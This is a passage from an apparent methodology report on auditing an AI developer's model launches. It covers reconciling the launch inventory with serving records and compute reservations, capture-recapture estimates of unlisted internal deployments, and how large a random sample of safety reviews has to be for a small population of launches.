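A hash alone can't identify a launch event, because the developer may launch the same weights more than once. For example, it could reuse a customer model internally with a different prompt and permission to change code. The auditor should match on the hash, the date and the place where the model runs, and add the prompt version where the records include one. Dates need some tolerance, because staff may enter a launch in the inventory a day or two after the first request. But if the tolerance is too wide, the auditor could count two updates in the same week as one.

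Auditors also have to turn logs into launch events before comparing them with the inventory. In the illustration, the serving records at first appear to show 27 launches. Two were load tests that no user saw, and one was an old snapshot restarting after a hardware failure. That leaves 24 launch events, of which 20 match the inventory.

| Type of event | Inventory | Serving records | On both | Known so far |
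|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned variants | 7 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Updates | 13 | 14 | 11 | 16 |
| Internal deployments | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 24 | 20 | 34 |

The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 20 = 34 distinct events, because adding the lists counts the 20 shared events twice. The inventory and the serving records each show 24 public launches, but eight public launches appear on only one of the two lists. If the auditor had compared only the totals, they might have stopped there and missed these eight.

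### Explaining the differences

When two sources of evidence conflict, the auditor should, under AS 1105, do whatever is necessary to resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. The illustration has 14 differences to resolve.

Ten events are in the inventory but not in the serving records. Six are internal deployments, which ran on the research cluster instead of the customer servers. Two are variants hosted by a cloud company, whose marketplace records confirm their dates. The last two are updates that changed only the system prompt, which the serving log misses because it records only the hash of the weights. None of the ten is an error in the inventory, but the auditor cannot use the serving records to find these three kinds of launch.

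Four events are in the serving records but not in the inventory, and these are more serious:

- Two are snapshots B and C behind the alias "assistant-latest". The team responsible for that product made an inventory entry when it first launched and none for later snapshots.
- One is an update that engineers abandoned after it had reached 5% of users.
- One is a variant that a sales team had fine-tuned for a single customer.

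The auditor needs evidence for each explanation of a mismatch between the inventory and the independent records. In accounting, "timing difference" is a common explanation, and an auditor should accept it only after seeing the matching entry in the neighbouring period. Similarly, if an engineer says a snapshot was "just a test", the auditor should check whether anyone outside the team used it.

The auditor then compares every launch in the records from two weeks either side of 31 December with both years' inventories, because launches near the period's end are the easiest to leave off both. In the illustration, one update answered its first request at 11:40 p.m. on 31 December in California. It was already 1 January in UTC, so the update belongs to the following year and isn't among the 34. The auditor checks that it appears in the next inventory. The auditor also reads January's bills and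 retirement notices for models that were in use during the old year. The sales team's customer received one such notice that its variant will close in March, which corroborates the serving log.

### Estimating how many events are on neither list

The auditor now knows of 34 events and wants to know how many are still missing. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of a fish population. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and count how many of the fish in it are marked. Gjertsen and colleagues trace the method to the Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen, who used it on plaice in a fjord in the 1890s.

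Here the inventory is the first catch and the serving records are the second. Of the 24 events in the serving records, 20 are also in the inventory, a share of 20/24, or 83%. If the serving records are a fair cross-section of all launches, the inventory should contain about 83% of all launches too. Calling the unknown total N:

30/N = 20/24

N = 30 × 24/20 = 36

This suggests that two events are on neither list. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* estimated unreported deaths with a formula that gives the same answer. The formula multiplies the number of events found only on one list by the number found only on the other, then divides by the number on both, which gives 10 × 4/20 = 2.

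The simple formula is biased when the numbers are small. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

(31 × 25)/21 − 1 = 35.9

The correction makes almost no difference here. The assumptions matter much more, and *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) sets them out:

- The population is closed, meaning that no events enter or leave it between the two lists.
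- The auditor has matched the lists perfectly.
- Neither list contains events that don't belong.
- On at least one list, every event has the same chance of appearing.
- The lists are independent, so an event's presence on one does not affect its chance of being on the other.

An auditor can work to meet the first three conditions by fixing the period, checking hashes and removing load tests. Missing even two of the 20 matches would have raised the estimate to 30 × 24/18 = 40. Independence is harder to establish because the auditor can't check it from the two lists, so the paper emphasises how the lists are designed.

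### What the compute reservations reveal

The auditor next asks for compute reservations, the bookings that teams make for processors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that no standard procedure exists for reporting on internally deployed models. It suggests that developers disclose, among other things, these models' share of internal computing, their relationship to public models, and roughly how many employees have access to them. An auditor can use the same facts to search for missing models.

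In the illustration, the six internal deployments in the inventory account for 55% of the processor time that teams reserved for running models internally. The auditor traces the other 45% through the job records and weight-storage logs and finds six more internal deployments. Three are coding agents that research teams set up for themselves, and one generates training data. Two are "helpful-only" models, which are trained to comply with any request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* reports that frontier companies often use such models in research. The total is now 40, so the two lists had missed six events rather than two.

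The estimate was too low because the lists were not independent. The inventory included 83% of the events in the serving records, but only 10 of the 16 events (63%) outside them. Public launches tended to be on both lists. Internal deployments could not appear in the serving records, so any that staff also left out of the inventory were on neither list. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that the two-list method often underestimates in public health and demography because an event on one list is more likely to be on the other.

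The standard variance formula for Chapman's estimate gives a 95% interval with an upper end of about 39.4, just below the true count of 40, so the auditor would not have seen from the interval that the estimate was too low. The interval accounts for chance variation in which events each list included, but it assumes that the lists are independent.

Splitting the events by type would have helped. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) discusses lists that cover different parts of a population, such as two lists that tend to capture people in different regions. For public launches alone, the estimate is 24 × 24/20 = 28.8, close to the 28 that the auditor eventually found. For internal deployments, the formula divides zero by zero, so there is no estimate. Chapman's version gives (7 × 1)/1 − 1 = 6, but it would return the inventory's own count however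 many internal deployments there were, so the result is not evidence that the six in the inventory are the only ones.

The auditor can also report how much the estimated total depends on assuming that the inventory and the serving records are independent. Of the events in the serving records, 20 were in the inventory and 4 were not, so the odds of being in the inventory were 5. Of the events outside the serving records, 10 were in the inventory and 6, later found through the compute reservations, were not, so the odds were about 1.67. The ratio of these odds is 3. The number of events missing from both sources is 2 multiplied by this ratio, so the total is 36 if the ratio is 1 (independence) and 40 if it is 3. Before finding the six events, the auditor could not have known the ratio, but could have reported that a ratio of 2 would give a total of 38 and a ratio of 5 would give 44.

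Real registers can do better than this. The Norwegian labour inspectorate recorded 171 deaths from injuries at work between 2000 and 2003, the mortality register recorded 141, and 98 were in both. The two-list estimate is 171 × 141/98, or 246. Pairing the inspectorate with the public compensation register gave an estimate of 265. When Gjertsen and colleagues combined four registers, they found 246 separate deaths and concluded that the estimates were highly valid. That conclusion is a little too strong, because some deaths may be in none of the four registers. The inspectorate also missed deaths systematically in road traffic, health and social services, and the military. A developer's missing launches are likely to be concentrated in particular areas too.

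The two-list estimate gives an auditor better grounds for continuing to search than for stopping. In the illustration, it correctly indicated that 34 was too low. But if it had equalled the known count, the auditor would still have needed to search for internal deployments.

The compute reservations may not show every internal deployment either. They include all six that staff had listed, which is encouraging, but a record that covers only 61% of internal deployments would still include all six about one time in 20. The illustration treats 40 as the complete population, though in a real audit it would be only the number found so far.

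### The ten events missing from the inventory

The auditor finds a review, signed before launch, for each of the 30 events in the inventory, but the ten events missing from the inventory had no such review.

| Type of event | Population | In the inventory, with a review | Missing, with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned variants | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Updates | 16 | 13 | 3 |
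| Internal deployments | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The true deviation rate is 10 in 40, or 25%, but the inventory alone would have given a rate of zero.

The same ten events lack both an entry and a review because staff at this developer request a safety review by filling in the form that creates the inventory entry. This arrangement is efficient and probably common, but it makes the inventory nearly useless for finding skipped reviews. The developer could reduce the problem by configuring its servers and research cluster to run a model for users only if it has an inventory number.

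The omissions are also uneven. Staff left out half of the internal deployments, but only four of the 28 public launches (14%) and none of the flagships. Everyone at the company knows when a flagship comes out, and its release involves lawyers, marketing staff and journalists. A research team can start using a new coding agent without telling anyone. An auditor who reconciled only the flagships would have found a perfect record. (The next section covers what a random sample of the 40 could show.)

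### When one team controls several records

The illustration worked because different people kept the records. Release managers kept the inventory, infrastructure engineers kept the serving logs and the cluster's managers kept the reservations. If one platform team ran all of these, an engineer with administrator rights could remove a launch from every record. Launches could also be left out by mistake. If the serving log took its list of models from the inventory and omitted requests to any other model, the two records would match every year, however many launches were missing.

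Medical researchers face this problem when the same person reports a case to more than one database. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that French hospital doctors code the diagnoses in one national database and are often responsible for reporting cases to the others. A case that a doctor overlooks may therefore be missing from all of them. The review recommends using at least three sources, because a third is needed to check whether two are independent.

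In Bohol, researchers found that two official sources of death records depended heavily on each other, so they merged them into one source and compared it with church records. An auditor should likewise count records from a single team as one source. Similarly, under AS 1105, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

To decide which records are independent, the auditor can ask who can add or delete entries in each one, whom those people report to, and which other systems supply its data. A shared data source is easy to overlook when the records belong to separate departments. For example, if an engineer's launch ticket automatically creates the billing code that finance uses, a launch without a ticket will be missing from both departments' records. The PCAOB staff list similar considerations for judging a company's internal data, including whether its source is independent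 of the people responsible for the figure under audit.

Records from outside the developer are a good remedy, provided they reach the auditor unaltered. For a variant that a cloud company hosts, the auditor should ask the cloud company for the dates, because someone may have removed a row from a file that the developer passes on. Under a recent amendment to AS 1105, financial auditors who receive such files should understand where the audited company got the information and how it handled it. They should also test whether anyone modified the information, or test the controls that would prevent this. The PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) gives the effective date as financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

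### What a signed management statement adds

At the end of the work, the auditor can ask a senior executive to sign a statement that the list of launches is complete, but this can't replace reconciliation. AS 1105 says that answers from company staff are not, by themselves, enough evidence to conclude whether a control is effective, and a signed statement is essentially a formal version of such an answer. In the illustration, an executive could have signed in good faith for 30 launches because nobody had told head office about the other ten.

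The statement is still useful because it makes a named person responsible for the answer. A careful executive will ask each team's head to confirm their part before signing, which may turn up a model that the records missed. The statement can also cover activity that leaves little trace in the company's systems, such as whether any staff ran a model on rented machines outside those systems.

The signed statement has to be specific to be useful. "We have disclosed all our models" leaves the signer free to decide what counts as a model. A better version gives the period, quotes the definition of a launch event, names the records the developer supplied, and confirms that nobody deleted or changed entries after the audit began. The auditor should attach the final list of 40, with the ten additions marked and any unexplained differences set out. Similarly, SAICA notes that in financial audits,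 management states in writing whether it considers uncorrected errors immaterial, with a summary of them attached.

The auditor should ask for the signed statement after the reconciliation, so that the signer confirms the corrected list, and should treat a refusal to sign as evidence. If the head of research will sign for the public models but not the internal ones, the auditor has good reason to check the compute reservations again.

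## What a random sample of forty launches can show

In the illustration, reconciliation produced a list of 40 launch events. The auditor checked every launch for a safety review and found that ten had none. Checking a random sample of the 40 and drawing a conclusion about the rest would take less time. Financial auditors do this routinely and take their sample sizes from published tables, but those tables assume a population of thousands.

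### How auditors set a sample size

In attribute sampling, an auditor tests a random sample for a yes-or-no property to draw a conclusion about the deviation rate in the population. Here the property is whether the developer completed a safety review before each launch. The auditor chooses three numbers in advance.

The tolerable deviation rate is the highest rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less if the auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more if other tests will provide some of it.

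The confidence level determines how often a bad population could pass. At 95% confidence, if the true rate were as high as the tolerable rate, the control would pass no more than 5% of the time. (This is different from a 95% chance that the control works, which would also depend on what the auditor knew beforehand.)

The third number is how many deviations the auditor expects to find in the sample. Planning for none gives the smallest sample, but then a single deviation fails the control. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large audit firms. Most used 90% to 95% confidence, expected no deviations and tolerated a deviation rate between 5% and 10%. Those choices give samples of 22 to 59 items.

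The calculation behind such figures is short. If 10% of a very large population are deviations, each random draw has a 90% chance of missing them, and n draws all miss with probability 0.9ⁿ. The auditor wants the smallest n that brings this down to 5%:

0.9²⁸ = 5.2%

0.9²⁹ = 4.7%

A 10% tolerable rate requires 29 items, all without deviations. A 5% rate requires 59, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. GAO gives 58 for the same inputs, presumably because it rounds 5.1% down, and the PCAOB's example uses 60.

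Allowing for one deviation in the sample raises the required sample size from 29 items to 46, and from 59 to 93. These figures appear in the AICPA's published tables. Derks (2024) checked the tables against direct calculation in *Benchmark against Appendix A (AICPA 2017)* and found a few discrepancies, such as a published sample size of 112 where the calculation requires 113, but the figures used here all match.

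### Forty launches instead of thousands

A sample of 59 is impossible with only 40 launches, and a sample of 29 is larger than necessary. The large-population formula assumes that every draw has the same chance of finding a deviation, but in a small population the chance rises with each draw that doesn't find one. If four of the 40 launches lack reviews, the first draw has a 10% chance of finding one of them. After 20 draws without a deviation, all four are among the 20 launches left, so the next draw has a 20% chance.

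Kato and Nakagawa (2026), in *Sequential Audit Sampling with Statistical Guarantees*, therefore model control testing with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a finite population. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) uses the same distribution for discrepancies between ballots and their records. For a population of N launches with D deviations, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is:

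C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is easier to calculate by asking where the deviations could be. Suppose the auditor checks 21 of the 40 launches, leaving 19 unchecked. For the sample to miss four deviations, the first must be one of the 19 unchecked launches out of 40, the second one of the remaining 18 out of 39, and so on:

(19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 93,024 / 2,193,360 = 4.2%

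With 20 launches checked, the same calculation gives 5.3%, so 21 is the smallest sample that rules out four or more deviations at 95% confidence. To rule out two or more, the auditor needs 31 launches, which leaves nine unchecked:

(9 × 8) / (40 × 39) = 72 / 1,560 = 4.6%

| Deviations to rule out among 40 | Lowest rate ruled out | Launches to check | Chance of missing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
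| 4 or more | 10% | 21 | 4.2% |
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 25 | 4.6% |
| 2 or more | 5% | 31 | 4.6% |
| 1 or more | 2.5% | 38 | 5.0% |

Small samples do badly. A sample of five misses all of four deviations 57% of the time:

(35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 57%

Even a sample of ten misses them 30% of the time.

The AICPA also publishes evaluation tables, which give the highest deviation rate still plausible after a given sample result. The next table compares the large-population figures, as McGraw Hill reproduces them, with exact results for 40 launches. All figures assume 95% confidence and a sample without deviations.

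| Launches checked | Highest plausible rate, large population | Highest plausible rate, 40 launches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.0% | 10% (4 launches) |
| 30 | 9.6% | 5% (2 launches) |
| 40 | 7.3% | 0% |
| 60 | 4.9% | Not possible |

The published table can be misleading here. An auditor who checked all 40 launches, found no deviations and then used the table would report that up to 7.3% of launches might be deviations.

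An auditor who finds a deviation in the sample may be tempted to draw more launches in the hope that they are fine. Two of the firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues let auditors double the sample and pass the control if no further deviations appear. GAO says such extensions are generally inappropriate unless the auditor planned for them in advance, and that a larger sample will not usually change the result much. An unplanned extension also raises the risk of passing a control that should fail. Suppose four of the 40 launches are deviations and the auditor draws 21. If the auditor passes the control only when the sample has no deviations, the risk of wrongly passing it is 4.2%. If the auditor responds to a single deviation by drawing ten more launches, and passes the control when those ten are fine, the risk rises to 6.2%.

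Kato and Nakagawa design stopping rules that keep the total risk within a set limit however often the auditor extends the sample. With only 40 launches, the auditor can instead check the other 19, which is simpler and gives the exact rate.

### A clean sample from an incomplete list

All these calculations assume that the auditor draws from the complete population. In the illustration, the developer's own inventory listed only 30 of the 40 launch events, and all 30 had reviews. If an auditor had accepted the inventory and drawn 20 launches from it, the sample would have contained no deviations. Using the formula, the auditor could have reported with 95% confidence that at most two of the 30 launches were deviations, a rate of 6.7%. The true rate across all 40 launches was 25%.

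The arithmetic would have been correct for the 30 listed launches, but the conclusion about the year would have been wrong, and checking all 30 would not have corrected it.

A random sample of only ten from the complete list of 40 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of the ten unreviewed launches. An auditor with limited time should therefore complete the list before enlarging the sample. An auditor who can't complete the list can still report a result for "the 30 launches in the developer's inventory", but not for the year's launches.

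### Whether sampling saves enough work

Sampling is attractive when it saves a lot of work, but the saving shrinks quickly as the population gets smaller. The figures below show this for a sample with no deviations at 95% confidence.

| Launch events in the year | Launches to check to rule out a rate of 5% or more | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 59 | 1% |
| 600 | 56 | 9% |
| 40 | 31 | 78% |

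For 40 launches, sampling saves the auditor nine checks, but one launch may have gone unreviewed. If it takes two hours to find a review and confirm its date, the auditor saves 18 hours, which seems too little to justify that uncertainty in a safety audit. The PCAOB says that auditors accept the uncertainty of sampling after weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong decision. When those factors don't justify the uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine all the data.

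The objection is weaker for tests that take a long time. An auditor might want to rerun a model's capability evaluations to check the review's conclusions. If that takes two weeks per launch, leaving out nine launches saves 18 weeks. The auditor could reasonably confirm that all 40 reviews exist and rerun the evaluations for only a sample of launches, though 31 reruns would probably still be too many. A smaller sample would be feasible, but the auditor would have to report how many faulty reviews it could have missed.

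### Whether one rate can describe dissimilar launches

It is statistically valid to put launches as different as a new flagship model and a reworded system prompt in one random sample. The hypergeometric formula doesn't require the launches to resemble each other. Each launch either had its review or didn't, and chance affects only which launches the auditor draws.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a paper on checking electricity grids for overloads, proves a similar result for items that are "arbitrary fixed quantities". It also proves that any error from applying the large-population formula to a finite population is conservative. The proof requires the auditor to choose the sample independently of the items' properties, and a random draw meets this requirement.

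The result is hard to use because deviation rates differ by type of launch. In the illustration, the overall deviation rate was 25%, but the share of launches without a review was zero for flagships, 12.5% for fine-tuned variants, 19% for updates and 50% for internal deployments. A reader who took 25% as a forecast would be too pessimistic about the next flagship and much too optimistic about the next internal deployment. It is still true and useful to report that ten of the 40 launches had no review, because that implies nothing about a typical launch.

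An auditor can sample each type separately, but has to test a larger share of a small group. The table gives the sample size needed to rule out a deviation rate of 25% or more at 95% confidence if the auditor finds no deviations.

| Type of event | Population | Deviations to rule out | Launches to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 4 | 1 or more | 4 |
| Fine-tuned variants | 8 | 2 or more | 6 |
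| Updates | 16 | 4 or more | 8 |
| Internal deployments | 12 | 3 or more | 7 |
| Four separate samples | 40 | | 25 |
| One sample of all types | 40 | 10 or more | 10 |

Drawing a separate conclusion for each of the four groups requires 25 checks in total, instead of ten for all the launches together. Both figures assume a 25% rate, which is a very lenient standard. At 10%, the four samples would total 33 of the 40 launches. The PCAOB notes that in tests of account balances, separating items into similar groups may reduce the required sample. That works when the auditor combines the groups' results into one total, but here the auditor wants a separate answer for each group, and the groups are tiny.

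### Whether a low rate can hide the launch that matters

Suppose only one of the 40 launches went unreviewed, but it was an internal coding agent with permission to alter training data. The deviation rate is 2.5%, below both of the usual tolerable rates. An auditor who checked all 40 and applied a 5% limit would pass the control, even though they knew which launch went unreviewed. Larger samples can't solve this, because the standard counts every deviation equally.

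Sampling also makes that launch easy to miss. A random sample of 21 of the 40 launches is very likely to include at least one of four deviations, but it has a 47.5% chance of missing any particular launch.

Inspectors of nuclear material instead base their target on the harm that missing material could do. As Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations For IAEA Safeguards*, the International Atomic Energy Agency usually measures the probability of finding at least one defective item if someone has diverted one "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount needed for a nuclear weapon. Inspectors therefore need to catch a diversion of that size even if the average rate of defects is low.

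An AI auditor can't measure the harm from a launch in physical units, but can ask for which launches a single missed review would be unacceptable. For account balances, the PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify accepting some sampling risk. A later section covers how to choose these launches. The cause of a deviation matters too. The PCAOB distinguishes carelessness and misunderstood instructions from fraud, which ordinarily calls for a broader investigation. Similarly, an executive knowingly ordering staff to skip one review would be more worrying than staff filing three forms a day late.

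### When the review process changes during the year

A developer may replace its review process partway through the year, for example by requiring an executive's signature from 1 July. The auditor then has two controls to test, each with its own population. If 20 of the 40 launches fell in each half of the year, the auditor would need to sample 16 from each half, or 32 in total, to rule out a 10% rate in each. A single sample of the whole year would need 21.

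One sample for the year can still validly estimate how many launches went unreviewed under whichever rule applied. But if all four unreviewed launches came before July, the rate would be 20% under the old process and zero under the new one, and the combined rate of 10% would describe neither. A regulator deciding whether to trust the developer next year would want the rate under the new process, while someone investigating a spring incident would want the rate under the old one.

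An auditor deciding whether to split the population can use GAO's advice on organisations with several offices, which is to consider how uniform the controls are, whether local staff can significantly change them, how much central oversight there is, and whether anyone needs separate conclusions. The same factors apply to research teams that run their own versions of a review. Splitting 40 launches by four types and two periods leaves groups of five on average. Checking four launches in a group of five would still miss a single deviation 20% of the time, so the auditor would have to check all five.

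### What random selection does well

Letting auditors rely on their own judgement also has drawbacks, including bias that they don't notice. In haphazard selection, auditors try to pick items without any pattern but don't use random numbers. Journal of Accountancy's *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (2001) describes an experiment in which 142 accounting students selected inventory bins and vouchers this way. The size and location of the items influenced their choices, and larger samples were no more balanced.

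An auditor picking model launches might similarly favour familiar product names or teams that keep tidy files. Five of the six firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, and only one said it required larger samples when auditors used it. If the experiment is a good guide, a larger sample wouldn't remove the bias. Selecting launches with random numbers would, and it takes almost no effort once the auditor has a list.

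Random selection is also hard to prepare for. If staff know the auditor always examines flagships, they can review those carefully and neglect everything else. In a random sample of 21 from 40, every launch has a 52.5% chance of selection, however obscure. To preserve this advantage, the auditor should fix the list before drawing the sample, keep the random seed so that others can reproduce the draw, and obtain the selected reviews before anyone has time to write new ones.

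Random selection also protects against misjudging which launches are risky. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to have only subtle effects, and xAI's trouble that July began with a change to code upstream of the model. An auditor who chose launches by apparent importance might have passed over both. A random draw might miss such a launch too, but its chance of including one doesn't depend on anyone having recognised the danger.

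Random sampling works best for frequent small updates. Suppose a developer makes 600 changes to prompts and filters in a year, all through one team and one review form. Checking 56 of them is manageable, and the average rate of unreviewed changes is more meaningful because the changes and the process are similar. If all 56 had reviews, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the 600 changes were unreviewed. Up to 29 changes could still be unreviewed, and one of them could be as damaging as the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt.

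## What audit guidance says about controls that operate rarely

Financial auditors often test controls that operate only a few times a year, such as a manager's monthly check of the bank accounts. Most use a customary table that sets the number of tests by how often the control operates, rather than calculating a sample size. The table's numbers are far smaller than the 31 of 40 launches an auditor would need to check to rule out a 5% deviation rate. An auditor who applied the table to AI launches would probably fail to find an isolated missed review.

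### Where the customary figures come from

Most of the table comes from the AICPA's guide to audit sampling. *Audit sampling* (November 2023), the FRC's review of methods at seven large UK firms, reproduces the AICPA's suggested figures: two tests for a quarterly control, two to four for a monthly one and five to nine for a weekly one. GAO's June 2026 manual credits the guide for the same figures and also lists three to eight tests for a control that operates twice a month. The AICPA apparently kept the figures when it issued a new edition in 2025, since GAO's manual came out later.

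Neither version has a row for an annual control. The usual figure of one test comes from other professional bodies and from firms' own practice. That test covers the whole population, so it is hardly a sample. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India's *Standard on Internal Audit (SIA) 5, Sampling* (2008) gives this figure, and specifies the year-end quarter plus one other for a quarterly control. Audit Assistant's *What is an appropriate way to select a sample for compliance testing?* quotes a former practitioner who used one test for an annual control and ten for a weekly one.

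| How often the control operates | US sampling guide | Seven UK firms' minimums | Indian standard | Former practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annually | No figure | No figure | 1 | 1 |
| Quarterly | 2 | 1–3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monthly | 2–4 | 2–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Twice a month | 3–8 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Weekly | 5–9 | 4–11 | 5–8 | 10 |

### What such small samples detect

If the control failed once in the year and the auditor picks at random, the chance of missing the failure is the share of the year left untested. An auditor who tests two months out of twelve has a 10/12, or 83%, chance of missing it. The table below also gives the chance of missing every failure when a quarter of the operations failed. The last column gives the largest number of failures that a sample without deviations can't rule out at 95% confidence.

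| Tests | Misses a single failure | Misses them all if a quarter failed | Failures still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 2 (50%) |
| 2 of 12 | 83% | 55% | 8 (67%) |
| 4 of 12 | 67% | 25% | 5 (42%) |
| 3 of 24 | 88% | 40% | 14 (58%) |
| 8 of 24 | 67% | 6% | 6 (25%) |
| 5 of 52 | 90% | 22% | 22 (42%) |
| 9 of 52 | 83% | 6% | 13 (25%) |

Even the largest sample in each range can't show on its own that a control failed less than 25% of the time, whereas auditors of frequent controls usually tolerate a failure rate of 5% to 10%. Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory* criticises auditors who follow such tables for assuming that a control always worked because it worked in the instances they tested. It says this is often untrue in large, well-known organisations. Wolters Kluwer sells audit software, so it has an interest in making this criticism, but the arithmetic supports it.

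### What the table takes for granted

The small sample sizes are easier to defend for the controls auditors normally test with them. A monthly bank reconciliation is the same task each month, usually done by the same person on the same form, so testing two months gives some evidence about the other ten. Launch reviews vary much more, so a good record on prompt changes is little evidence about flagship models. A flagship's review might take a month and involve outside testers, while the review of a prompt change takes one engineer an afternoon.

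The table's figures are also meant for controls that rarely fail. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India limits its figures to manual controls for which the auditor expects to find no deviations, and uses the higher figure in each range when the risk of failure is higher. Linford & Co, a US firm that audits service companies, tests three months of a monthly control and fails the control if any month has a deviation. It is more forgiving with large populations. In its example of security training for 389 employees, it tests 25 people first, expands the sample to 40 and then 60 as deviations appear, and fails the control only at the third deviation.

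An auditor examining an AI developer for the first time has little reason to expect no deviations. Few developers have committed to checking internally that their reviews happen, so there may be no earlier results to consult.

Finally, the auditor needs other evidence, which GAO says often counts for more when a control operates rarely. An auditor who tests two bank reconciliations will probably also confirm the year-end balance with the bank, which could expose a serious error from any month. A safety review has no equivalent of the bank balance, because a model may behave well for a year after skipping its review or behave badly after passing it.

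GAO classes these tests as nonstatistical selection, not sampling, and the auditor can draw conclusions from them only about the items tested. It also has the auditor record why the work is enough to trust the untested items, so an auditor who checked two launches out of twelve would need a written reason for trusting the other ten. If the launches differ in purpose, team and risk, such a reason seems hard to give.

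### How seven large firms set their sample sizes

The FRC reviewed PwC, Deloitte, KPMG, EY, Mazars, BDO and Grant Thornton. Their minimum sample sizes for controls that operate rarely were close to the American figures. This is not fully independent support for those figures, because six of the seven firms base their control tests at least partly on the same AICPA guide. Three of those six also use another statistical model, such as the Poisson distribution. The seventh firm doesn't use a statistical model for these sample sizes.

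The firms differed more on frequent controls. For a control that operates several times a day, sample sizes ranged from 10 to 60 when the auditor planned for no deviations. Auditors rarely use either extreme. The largest samples are for cases such as relying on a single control, and the smallest are for low-risk controls from which the auditor needs little assurance. Two firms let auditors plan for one deviation, which raises the sample from 25 to 40.

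Firms also differed in how much they left to the auditor's judgment. Three firms listed reasons to test more than the minimum, such as weaknesses elsewhere in the company or the importance of the control, but not every firm told its staff how many extra items to test. Most of those reasons would apply in an AI audit, so an auditor whose firm gave no number would have to choose the increase without guidance.

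The FRC found no significant deficiencies in the written methods and mainly criticised how auditors applied them. The auditors explained their key judgements poorly, and usually gave no reason for believing that other work had already provided assurance. In several inspections they overestimated that assurance and tested too few items. Some recorded their selection as random when they had picked items haphazardly. The FRC also criticised some firms for struggling at first to explain how their methods had developed from statistical models, in some cases because decades had passed.

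Most of these criticisms concern tests of account balances rather than controls, and the FRC looked at working papers from only eight inspections. Still, the most common fault, overstating the strength of other evidence, would also do the most damage to an audit of launches, because the customary table is safe only when that evidence is strong.

### Why launches have no frequency

A calendar shows how many monthly reconciliations there should be, so the auditor can easily see if April's is missing. A launch review depends on an event rather than a date, so a skipped review leaves no gap in a sequence. The customary sample-size table can omit a completeness test for calendar controls because the population is known from the calendar. For launches, the auditor has to finish reconciling the list of launches before knowing which row of the table to use.

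In the illustration, the inventory lists 30 launches and the full population is 40. Both numbers fall between the table's rows for 24 and 52 operations, so the suggested sample size would be much the same for either. The inventory omits the ten unreviewed launches, so no sample from it could reveal them. A random sample of five from the complete list would miss all ten 22% of the time, and a random sample of nine would miss them 5% of the time.

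An average frequency can also hide clusters of launches. A developer with forty launches a year averages one every nine days, but might make eight of them in the week before a conference and none in the following month. Reviewers are most likely to fall behind in the busy week. Monthly controls don't cluster this way, so an auditor used to the table might not think to look for busy weeks.

Auditors who start before the year ends face a further difficulty. GAO notes that they may do most control testing on the first nine or ten months and cover the rest later. If they draw one sample for the whole year, they have to estimate how many items are still to come, and GAO advises estimating high so that every item has a chance of selection. Accountants can estimate December's invoices from November's, but an AI developer may launch nothing in December or launch its most important model of the year.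 The auditor should therefore add late launches to the list when they happen.

### A developer with 4, 12 or 40 launches

The next table applies the nearest row to three developers, again assuming that it takes two hours to find a review and confirm its date.

| Launches in the year | Nearest row | Tests suggested | Chance of missing one unreviewed launch | Extra time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
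| 4 | Quarterly | 2 | 50% | 4 hours |
| 12 | Monthly | 2–4 | 83% to 67% | 20 to 16 hours |
| 40 | Weekly | 5–9 | 88% to 78% | 70 to 62 hours |

For four launches, using the table's sample size instead of testing every launch saves half a day but leaves the auditor with even odds of missing the one failure, which no sensible auditor should accept. The saving is two or two and a half working days for 12 launches and nearly two weeks for 40. Those two weeks of extra testing are a real expense, but a small one for a company that spends heavily on training each model.

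GAO's statistical method offers no way out for the largest of the three. It asks for 45 items with no deviations, at 90% confidence, and the developer has only 40. (GAO intends that method for controls that operate more than once a week, and allows a specialist to calculate a smaller sample for a small population.)

*Tests of Controls Sampling Guidance*, a forum post, describes one small internal audit team's rule for controls that have no fixed schedule. The team tests every item if there are fewer than five, and five items if there are fewer than 50. Under this rule, an auditor would test all the launches at the developer with four, and five at each of the other two. A sample of five has a 58% chance of missing a single failure among 12 launches and an 88% chance among 40. The post is anonymous and gives no reasoning, so it shows only that somebody uses such a rule.

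### When to test every launch

The standards permit testing every item but seldom require it. The FRC explains that the British standard on audit evidence lets auditors test all items, select specific ones, or draw a sample. GAO says auditors "may determine" that they need to test every operation of a control that runs only once or twice a year. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India notes that for small populations, sampling is often less efficient than other ways of getting enough evidence.

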